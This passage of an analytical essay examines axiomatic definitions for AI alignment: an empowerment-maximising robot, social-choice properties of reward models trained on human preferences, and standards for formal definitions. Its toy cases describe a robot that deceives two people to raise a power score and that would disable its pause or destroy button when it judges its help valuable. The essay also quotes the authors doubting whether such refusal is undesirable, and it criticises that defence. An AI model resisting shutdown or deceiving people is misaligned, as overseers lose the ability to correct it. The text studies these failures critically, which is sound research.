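It follows that capability is some transformation of an average over the next step, but the axioms don't determine which transformation. Heitzig and Potham thought that further axioms would be hard to defend or complicated to state. They called it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" and chose the simplest transformation, which multiplies the expected capability at the next step by a discount factor. Capability is then the discounted probability of attaining the goal, a cross between reachability and attainable utility.

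This choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. In the first situation, Ann has an even chance of attaining her goal at the next step and otherwise never will. In the second, she is sure to reach a state where her capability is 0.6. The simplest form gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the first and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the second, so the second is better. The axioms also allow us to square the capabilities before averaging and take the square root afterwards. The first situation then scores 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64, while the second still scores 0.54, so the first is better.

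The second level combines a person's capabilities for all possible goals into one number, *I*. The axioms are more demanding here:

- Neutrality: it matters how attainable the goals are, but not which goals they are.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power.
- A goal that the person can't reach adds nothing.
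- Reliability: moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay: reducing every capability by the same proportion doesn't change which situation gives more power.
- Additivity: if a person's life has two independent parts, and each goal combines one from either part, the power in the two parts adds up.

The first four axioms imply that we must transform each capability, add up the results and transform the total. Reliability and delay then leave only one kind of inner transformation, which raises each capability *C* to a power ζ greater than 1. Additivity makes the outer transformation a logarithm. If Ann can choose among 4 jobs and 8 homes, she has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = 5 is the sum of log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂ 8 = 3. The formula is

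*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals. The base of 2 is only a choice of unit, the bit. The exponent is a more substantial choice, as the following examples show. (An exponent of 1 violates the reliability axiom.)

| What the person can attain | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals for certain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four goals, each with probability ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |
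| Eight goals, each with probability ½ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of ζ = 2, mainly because it puts full control and pure chance equally far from zero. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits. If the outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the sum is *k* × (1/*k*)^ζ, which is 1/*k* when ζ = 2, so the person has −log₂ *k* bits.

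The argument doesn't fit well with another of their axioms, which requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. Under that axiom the person has always attained something already, so the sum is at least 1 and power is never negative. The case of pure chance that the symmetry needs can't arise. (The table above leaves out this extra goal too.)

The exponent also affects how many options the robot offers. Suppose it can offer a person any number of options, and the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With an exponent of 2, the robot offers about 19 options. The person then picks the right one just over half the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options they would have only 1.5 bits, because they would usually pick the wrong one. The robot would offer about 38 options with an exponent of 1.5, and about half of 19 with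 an exponent of 3. A robot that maximised the older empowerment measure would offer as many options as possible.

Neutrality can be hard to accept because it implies that choosing among 32 shades of beige paint gives a person 5 bits of power, while being able to leave prison or stay gives 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the result depends on how finely the model divides goals. They suggest treating every state as a goal, which removes one arbitrary choice, but the 32 shades could still be 32 states.

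### Power across people

A robot that helps one person can take power away from others without anyone intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one user's empowerment in small grid worlds shared with a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with a reference assistant. An office assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager could have a similar effect.

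Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everybody's power into a single number, *P*. Some of the axioms are familiar. *P* depends only on how much power each person has and not on who has it, it rises continuously with each person's power, and people who are equally powerful in two situations don't affect the comparison. The delay axiom applies again, and if there is only one person, power in independent parts of life still adds up. The others are more unusual:

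- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases *P*, as long as they don't change places.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

Given the rest of the list, either of the last two is enough to force the formula

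*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum covers all people and ξ, which is greater than 0, measures aversion to inequality. Each person's term shrinks as that person gains power, and a smaller sum means a larger *P*.

Let ξ be 3. A person with 1 bit contributes 2⁻³ = 1/8 to the sum, and a person with 0 bits contributes 1. Eight people with 1 bit each contribute 1 in total. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person contributes 1 and the other seven still contribute something, however powerful they become. The total therefore stays above 1, and no gain to the seven can make up for the loss. In general, this protects a person against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others, which is only one other person when ξ = 1, the value chosen in 2025.

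Heitzig and Potham connect this protection with the idea of minimal individual rights, but it weakens quickly as the number of people grows, and most people would expect more from a right. With eight others instead of seven, raising each of them from 1 bit to anything above 2 bits makes up for the loss. With a million others, a gain of four millionths of a bit each is enough.

The disempowerment focus has the stranger consequence that every birth would count as a loss. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves *P* unchanged, and *P* falls whenever anybody has less power, so adding a person with limited power must lower *P*. This doesn't matter in the toy cases, where the number of people never changes. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, but this one already follows from two of their axioms.

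### Power over time and under uncertainty

The robot should also care about the future, so the next level combines the values of *P* at successive moments. Most of the axioms carry over, including one under which an extra final moment of unlimited power changes nothing. Two other axioms concern timing. Adding the same moment to the start of two histories doesn't change which is better, and if two successive moments differ in power, it is better for the one with more power to come first.

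Heitzig and Potham conclude that three forms are possible: a discounted sum of *P*, a form that favours uneven power over time and a form that favours steady power. They choose the last, which is

*T* = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−η*P*ₜ),

where γ is the robot's discount factor and η is its aversion to unevenness. With η = 1 and no discounting, two moments with 2 bits each give *T* = 1, while one with 1 bit and one with 3 bits give about 0.68.

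The choice was unnecessary, because the axiom about the extra final moment already excludes the other two forms. In both, a moment of unlimited power would make the total infinite. The same axiom implies that an extra moment of ordinary power lowers the total, so whoever builds the model must make sure that the robot can't improve its score by ending the model's history early.

The last level deals with uncertainty about which history will occur. Here the axioms do leave a choice. The robot could maximise the average of *T*, or it could favour or avoid uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham want it to avoid uncertainty, so they use

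*L* = −log₂ E[2^(−ρ*T*)],

where E stands for the average over possible histories and ρ is greater than 0. If ρ = 1, an even chance of *T* = 1 or *T* = 3 is worth about 1.68, compared with 2 for a certain *T* = 2. This value of ρ also lets the robot calculate *L* one step at a time.

The axioms also don't determine the order of the levels. Suppose Ann has 3 bits of power and Bob has 1 every day. If they took turns having 3 bits instead, *P* would be the same every day, so *L* would be the same as under the permanent hierarchy. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over time and then combines the people. Over two days, with ξ = 2, η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, taking turns scores 0.36 and the hierarchy scores −0.09. They kept the original order mainly for practical reasons, such as having a measure of everybody's power at a given moment.

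The axioms thus single out a family of measures rather than one. The family has six free parameters: two discount factors plus ζ, ξ, η and ρ. Users must also supply the set of possible goals and the model of human behaviour.

A seventh parameter governs how strictly the robot pursues *L*. Heitzig and Potham (2025) expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and maximising it might sacrifice those aspects. The robot therefore favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. Heitzig and Potham point out that if such a robot had access to a switch that destroys the world, there would be some chance of it flipping the switch.

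### What the robot does in toy cases

In one example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot can act on the first order or ask for confirmation, starting again if the answers don't match. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the person, their capability to get what they want is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. In the 2025 version, the robot asked twice, because the calculation left out the delay in the final round and so underestimated how much extra questions reduce the person's capability.

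The robot also has a reason to make commitments. Suppose it can do A or B and the person has two buttons. If it does A without asking, the person can attain one goal, which gives 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't reveal how, the person has to guess and attains each goal with probability ½. With an exponent of 2, this gives log₂(2 × (½)²) = −1 bit. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person can attain either goal for certain and has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, if the person is fully rational, a maximising robot loses nothing by committing to what it would have done anyway, and usually gains.

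They also ran a small experiment in 2025. A locked door separated a simulated person from a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

A less welcome result is that the robot may give everything to one person, despite the axiom of inequality aversion. Suppose that a share *m* of some resource gives a person *m*² bits of power, and ξ = 1. If two people split the resource equally, each gets a quarter of a bit, and their terms add up to about 1.68. If one person gets everything, the terms are ½ and 1, which add up to 1.5, and the robot prefers the lower sum. The axiom doesn't prevent this because it favours equal power for a fixed total, and here an equal split halves the total power.

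In another case, the robot deceives people. Two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each has one goal.

| Choices | Chance that each attains their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | ¾ and ¾ |
| One cooperates and the other doesn't | ⅓ for the one who cooperates, 1 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | ⅙ and ⅙ |

Each person does better by cooperating only if the other won't. With correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other doesn't. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this gives *P* = −log₂ (9 + 1), or about −3.3. If the robot convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and *P* rises to about −1.8. Heitzig and Potham suggest an additional penalty for false beliefs, but it doesn't follow from their axioms.

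### The pause button and the destroy button

In the last toy case, the robot's help lets a person attain more. The robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, and can disable either. A working button gives the person some power, because they might want to pause or destroy the robot. But if they press it, they lose the robot's help, temporarily or for good.

In the numerical example, the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. If the chance of a pause is 1%, the formulas imply that the robot leaves the destroy button working only when the chance of the person using it is below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

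The 2026 proof describes the 100 and 90 as bits of power but calculates with them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 version did. Using bits throughout makes the robot's tolerance depend heavily on how useful it is. Suppose its help adds 3 bits, which means that the person can attain eight times as many goals. Let ξ = η = 1, ignore discounting, and count the term that each step adds to the sum in *T* as a cost of 1 when both buttons are disabled. A working pause button adds 1 bit, so the cost is ½ while the robot runs and 8 × ½ = 4 while it is on pause. If *p* is the chance of a pause, the robot leaves the button working when

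½(1 − *p*) + 4*p* < 1,

which means when *p* is below 1/7. If the robot's help adds 10 bits, the limit is 1 in 1,023. A very useful robot would therefore disable even the pause button, unless people almost never used it.

An agent like this violates the second of the 2015 corrigibility desiderata, that an agent should have no incentive to prevent its own shutdown. None of the axioms mentions shutdown or self-preservation, and most sound reasonable on their own. Neutrality is probably the axiom most responsible, since under it destroying the robot is a goal no more important than having a certain colour of paint. But people want an off switch mainly to protect their other goals in case the robot is wrong about them. The toy case leaves out this benefit because the robot is always right about how much it helps.

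Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They say it is "not clear" whether this is undesirable, since the robot would refuse only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it. This argument has some merit, because a person might press the destroy button by accident, or against the interests of everyone else who depends on the robot.

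However, the defence relies on the formula and the robot's model being right, and Heitzig and Potham doubt both. They gave the robot a soft objective because the formula will almost certainly miss something, and they warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would disable the button when people most needed it. The two buttons are also hard to separate outside a toy model. People who can pause a machine can usually take it apart, so a robot that expected this would have the same reason to disable the pause button.

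Potham also took the opposite position in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), which develops Harms's proposal to make corrigibility to particular people an AI's only goal. Under this proposal, even a general concern for human power would be a competing aim. The paper's list of essential characteristics includes "unconditional deference", which means accepting shutdown or modification without resistance, deception or manipulation. The AI would protect itself only as a tool for those people, and a shutdown command would immediately override this self-protection. Heitzig and Potham cite the paper when they say their own robot would be corrigible, but the robot meets only a weaker standard.

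Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot's model could include a small chance that the robot will become corrupted and start minimising human power. They propose this to protect people against a failure of the system and don't apply it to the two buttons, but it could reduce the conflict, because it would give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working. The robot would still weigh that reason against the value of its help, whereas Potham and Harms want it to defer without weighing anything.

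If we added an axiom that the robot must never disable the destroy button, no measure in the family would satisfy the longer list. Whatever parameter values we choose, we can imagine help so valuable that a maximising robot would disable the button to protect it. Sen described this risk when he called adding axioms "brinkmanship". To guarantee that the robot never disables the button, we have to either give shutdown a special status, which would violate neutrality, or impose a separate rule that limits what the robot may do to increase human power.

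## What has the axiomatic method found about training models on human preferences?

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot so that it would not have to learn what people want. Developers of language models usually train them on people's preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical reward, and train the language model to produce answers with high rewards without drifting too far from its original behaviour. To fit the reward model, they usually look for the rewards that make the raters' choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The rater is equally likely to prefer either answer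 if their rewards are equal, and has a 73% chance of preferring x if its reward is higher by 1.

Fitting a reward model estimates a judgement that raters share if they disagree only because they make mistakes, but it merges their preferences into a single ranking if they want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting the model is then a way of aggregating preferences, so we can ask which axioms it satisfies.

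### The standard fit ranks answers as the Borda count does

Suppose five raters compare every pair among three answers, with the same rankings as the voters in the earlier Borda example: three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. (Only the differences matter.)

| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Chance according to the fit |
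|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted chances of winning differ from the actual shares for every pair, but each answer's total is the same in both. For B, the fitted chances are 58% + 82% = 140%, and the actual shares are 40% + 100% = 140%. The totals always match, because raising an answer's reward improves the fit whenever its predicted wins fall short of its actual wins. An answer with a higher reward also has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers by total wins. The Borda count ranks them the same way, with B first, A second and C last.

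The result assumes that each answer can have its own reward and that raters compare all pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues trace the key step to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The fit therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count does. Without C, A would lead B by three raters to two. C might be a clumsy paraphrase of B, and language models produce many near-copies. Ariel Procaccia and others have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Their guarantee assumes that raters split almost evenly between near-identical answers, so it doesn't cover this example, where everyone prefers B to C. The method also requires someone to decide how similar answers must be to count as close.

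Many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, as the Copeland rule does, and A comes first.

### Unanimous preferences that the reward reverses

So far the fit at least satisfies Pareto, since an answer that everybody prefers to another gets a higher reward. But a real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates the reward from features of the answer instead of giving every answer a separate number.

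Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), using a model they call linear social choice. Each answer has a fixed list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater's ranking also comes from a weighted sum, and the method takes every rater's complete ranking as input. A loss function penalizes each disagreement with a rater, and the method chooses the weights with the lowest total penalty. Ge and colleagues proved that with almost any convex loss function, including the Bradley-Terry one, the result can violate both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. If a weighted sum can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return that ranking.

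Their proof uses six answers and two groups of raters. Every rater prefers one answer to a near-copy of it, but the fitted reward ranks the near-copy higher. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that the proof contains an incorrect value but that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler case that shows why this happens. There are one rater, three answers and two features, and the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1. With the numbers below, the best fit has weights of about 0.998 and 0.056.

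| Answer | Features | Rater's score (weights 0.5 and 1) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the fitted model ranks B above C. Putting nearly all the weight on the first feature widens the gaps between A and the other two, which lowers the loss considerably. B and C are so alike that ranking them correctly hardly lowers it. Ge and colleagues set no limit on the weights, but disagreement among raters has an effect similar to a limit, because a wide gap between two answers' scores adds a large penalty for each rater who prefers the lower-scored one.

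Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto can still fail when the reward function is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights.

Ge and colleagues also tried counting only the majority's choice on each pair. This restores pairwise majority consistency, but they proved that no rule using only the majority's choices can satisfy Pareto if its ranking must come from a weighted sum. Without that requirement, some of these rules, such as the Copeland rule, do satisfy Pareto.

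### Majority preferences that no reward can represent

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025; accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) shows that, if there are no ties, a reward can rank every pair of answers as the majority does exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

Liu and colleagues then calculated how likely cycles are. Suppose each rater's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. With at least three raters and n answers, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They proved a similar result for raters who tend to agree. In that model, each answer has a weight within fixed limits, and each rater builds a ranking from the top down by drawing from the remaining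 answers with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Unlike adding answers, adding raters makes cycles rarer in the second model, provided the set of answers is fixed and their weights differ. An answer with twice the weight of another ranks above it in two-thirds of rankings, and with more raters, the majorities follow the weights more closely.

The theorem is strong evidence that no reward will match the majority on every pair, but it gives little reason to think the mismatch matters. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, and a single three-way cycle forces a reward to contradict the majority on only one of them. The fixed limits also cap the factor by which one answer can be better than another, but some real answers are nonsense that nobody would choose.

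A reward model's features affect how many preference cycles it has to fit. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider a case where raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. If two of the answers have identical features, the model must give them the same reward, which misrepresents the raters' preference between them. If the features distinguish all three, a perfect fit would require each answer's reward to exceed the next one's by log 2 all the way around the cycle, which is impossible. In experiments on three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found that total error was lowest with an intermediate number of features.

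### Why this is not Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to these results. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues review its conditions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit doesn't satisfy one of them, independence, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The Pareto failures disappear when every answer can have its own reward, so they have a different cause. Liu and colleagues also distinguish their result from Arrow's, since they ask whether a reward can match the majority, not whether a rule can meet Arrow's conditions.

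A language model also produces answers rather than a ranking. A theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that select a single winner, but a language model can give different answers at different times.

### Constructions that meet more of the axioms

Ge and colleagues showed that their axioms are compatible by constructing a rule that satisfies them. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum can put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference. Besides satisfying Pareto and pairwise majority consistency, the rule ranks an answer first if most raters do, and keeps the top answer first if it gains support.

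The rule does not minimise a loss, although developers normally train reward models that way. It also lacks separability, which roughly requires that two groups with the same collective ranking keep it when they merge. Ge and colleagues found another linear rule that is separable but violates Pareto, and it lost its separability when they forced it to satisfy Pareto. They call their results theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing training methods.

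Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss function and restrict the data, much as Duncan Black restricted voters' preferences. They assume a linear reward, comparisons that point in every direction of the feature space equally often, and the same distance between the two answers in every comparison. Under these and some further assumptions, the fitted reward satisfies Pareto even for pairs that nobody compared, but it can still violate pairwise majority consistency. This work is also theoretical, but it suggests that developers could repair the reward by choosing or reweighting the comparisons.

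Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. This makes the Pareto condition more relevant in practice, because three principles will often give the same ranking of two answers, while thousands of raters rarely will. Few people would want a reward that favours the less helpful and more harmful of two answers.

Nasipuri and colleagues relax the linear form of the reward. If three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear reward can never rank the middle one first. Adding a separate correction of 1.001 to that answer's reward solves the problem, and they look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. When majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of those preferences to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one.

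These corrections exist only for answers that raters have already compared. For new answers, a developer can use only the linear part, which may violate the axioms. A second version of the method therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part. On a dataset of real people's preferences, its linear reward had 16% fewer violations than the standard linear fit. The comparison covered only the reward functions, not language models trained on them.

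### Training towards a lottery

Another response to cycles is to replace the single ranking with a maximal lottery, a random mixture of answers that no other answer or mixture beats on average. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Against always answering A, B loses by 10 points and C wins by 30, so the lottery's average margin is ½ × (−10) + ⅙ × 30 = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero.

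Nash learning from human feedback, introduced at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to training. It uses the predicted preference between two answers directly, without turning it into a reward, and trains a model against versions of itself until no rival would win more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind on a language model that had to name a colour. With cyclic preferences over three colours, the model learned to give each about 33% of the time. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms, suitably restated, so allowing lotteries replaces an impossibility with a characterisation, as it did in the example of Ann and Bob's coin toss.

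Lotteries protect minorities only in some cases. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, Nash learning mixes its answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others by majority. In the five-rater example, A beats both B and C, so a fully trained model would always give A and ignore the two raters who rank it last. Such a winner becomes less likely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n in the models Liu and colleagues studied.

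Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use more information about each person instead. They assume that developers know everyone's utility function, and that each utility is a weighted sum of features. Finding the model that gives people the highest average welfare then becomes a standard optimisation problem, to which developers can add limits on the harm to any person or group. They illustrate this with real preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and language models' answers. The approach requires comparing utility between people, which developers must justify separately.

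### Measuring the worst loss

Distortion is the quantitative alternative to axioms. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users' average utility can be as low as half the best achievable.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the answer they prefer. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

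(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, this is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that about 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A wins about 99% of its comparisons among the first group and 38% among the second, or half overall. The other answers also win half of their comparisons, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. But A has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other answer. A method that can't identify A will usually choose another answer, although A would give users 2.5 times as much utility on average.

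Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. When β is 5, it secures at least 39% of the best average utility. The Borda count does worse, but its distortion can't exceed the square of Nash learning's bound. That square is about 6.4 when β is 5, so the Borda count secures at least 16% of the best average utility.

The difference can be much larger when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, raters mostly compare other answers with one that the original model almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons makes RLHF less accurate on the answers that the model does give, and the model produces the wrong one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons match the original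 model's own answers.

A model can do well on average and still do poorly for some group of users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to every group on a list, even overlapping ones, by letting the model answer members of different groups differently. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A second test used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. Neither test involved training a language model.

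### Choosing a training method

A proof that a method violates an axiom shows that a bad case exists, but not how common or serious such cases are. In the example with one rater, reversing B and C matters very little to the rater, since the scores of B and C differ by only 0.05. But developers can check for this kind of failure without knowing anyone's utilities. They can collect the pairs that all the raters or principles rank the same way and see whether the reward ranks them that way too.

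An axiom is also useful only if violating it is a fault. In the five-rater example, the standard fit puts B first although the majority prefers A. Suppose the three raters who favour A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A, so violating the axiom gives the raters a better result on average.

Distortion is more useful for choosing between methods because it puts them on one scale. For example, the unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit and Nash learning both satisfy Pareto, but when β is large, the worst-case distortion of the Bradley-Terry fit is at least about twice that of Nash learning. But these bounds depend on stronger assumptions. Utilities must be comparable between people, β must be the same for everyone, and the analysis treats one prompt at a time, ignoring errors in generalising to others. The bounds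 also describe the worst possible population, and the coffee ratings suggest that real losses can be much smaller.

Average utility also doesn't reflect how evenly people benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average, so they score the same on distortion, although many people would prefer the first. With only one comparison from each rater, no training method can reliably choose the first, because a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons from each rater are enough under fairly mild conditions, so developers who care how evenly people benefit have to plan for this when they collect the data.

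## By what standards can a formal definition be judged?

Distortion puts training methods on one scale, but it doesn't show whether average utility is the right thing to measure. That depends on what makes a formal definition good, and philosophers, economists and alignment researchers have proposed different standards.

### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he required four things of the replacement:

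- Similarity: people can use it in most cases where they used the old concept, though some differences are acceptable.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales in everyday speech. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept departs from the everyday one, but the animals it covers have much more in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations that hold for all of them.

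The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this can change the subject. Someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and theorems about a different one may not help. Holtman's critic had a similar complaint about agents that are "corrigible" only in a formal sense. Carnap also gave no rule for how much similarity to give up for more fruitfulness.

### Definitions that survive optimisation

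John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued for a stricter standard in a 2022 essay, *Why Agent Foundations?* A rough definition may be good enough for describing a system, but a powerful optimiser that uses it as a target will find the cases where it doesn't match the intended idea. Wentworth wants definitions that stay correct even when optimised for, and calls them "True Names".

One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose an engineer wants a signal Y to reveal nothing about a secret X, and trains a system to make the correlation between them zero. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the correlation is zero, but anyone who sees that Y is 0 knows that X is 0. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, and it falls to zero only when Y reveals nothing about X.

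Harms's formula for corrigibility fails this standard, since an AI that maximised it would cause famines. The standard is hard to apply in advance, because no general test separates a True Name from a formula whose flaw nobody has found yet. It is also too strict for a measure that nobody optimises. A headcount of poor people is a reasonable way to compare poverty in two countries, even though a government that tried only to reduce the headcount would help those just below the poverty line and neglect the poorest.

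### Proposing an algorithm and trying to break it

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation founded by Paul Christiano, works on algorithms instead of definitions. One researcher, the "builder", proposes a way of training an AI system. Another, the "breaker", describes a plausible situation in which the method produces a dangerous system. The builder then revises the proposal and the breaker tries again.

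The Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* imagines an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Its owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has tampered with the cameras. The builder suggests training the AI to answer questions in cases where people already know the answers. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. Such an AI would answer every training question correctly, but it would still say a stolen diamond was there if the tampered cameras showed it.

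This method is quick because the breaker needs only a coherent story, not an experiment. A proposal that survived every such story would also be safe whatever engineers later discovered about real neural networks. Shah set a similarly high bar for impact measures. But researchers may discard a method that would have worked in practice, where the breaker's situation never arises. And a breaker who finds nothing may only lack imagination, as the long-unnoticed flaw in Harms's formula suggests.

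### Axioms that explain an outcome

Researchers usually use axioms to compare or justify general rules. In a 2019 essay, *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia argued that axioms should also help explain particular outcomes to the people affected.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a flat that costs 1,000 a month. Ann values the large room at 700 and the small one at 300, while Bob values them at 600 and 400. A fair-division program gives Ann the large room for 650 and Bob the small one for 350. One justification for this division is that it is envy-free, which means that nobody would rather have another person's room at that room's price. Ann and Bob each value their own room at 50 more than its price and the other's room at 50 less than its price, and both can check this for themselves. An axiom like additivity, which Shapley used, would help less because it compares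 the present case with others that never happened.

But a good explanation can be incomplete. Any price between 600 and 700 for the large room is free of envy, so envy-freeness doesn't explain why Ann pays exactly 650. Some valuable axioms also require comparing several cases. For example, a voter can't tell from a single election whether a rule rewards people for lying about their preferences.

### Impossibility as a design rule

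In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) contends that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. Guo calls an impossibility result a "design specification" if engineers can compute where the limit lies from known features of their system, if crossing the limit worsens performance by a stated amount, and if the result leads to a rule about what to do instead.

Some systems, for example, retrieve documents, add them to a prompt and then generate an answer. A single score for the whole system can't show which of the three stages failed. Guo argues that a system with *k* stages needs at least *k* independent scores, which gives engineers a simple rule for designing tests.

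Guo's main example is a limit on how many steps a language model can reason through before its accuracy collapses. For a network with *L* layers and a width of *d*, Guo estimates the limit as

2.74 × ln *L* × √(ln *d*).

With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives a limit of about 27 steps. Guo recommends letting the model reason alone up to the limit, adding repeated checks up to twice the limit, and handing longer problems to an external tool. The theorem establishes only how fast the limit can grow with the size of the network. The 2.74 comes from fitting a curve to twelve models, including old ones such as GPT-2 and Llama-2, so the 27-step limit is partly an empirical estimate and may not hold for newer systems.

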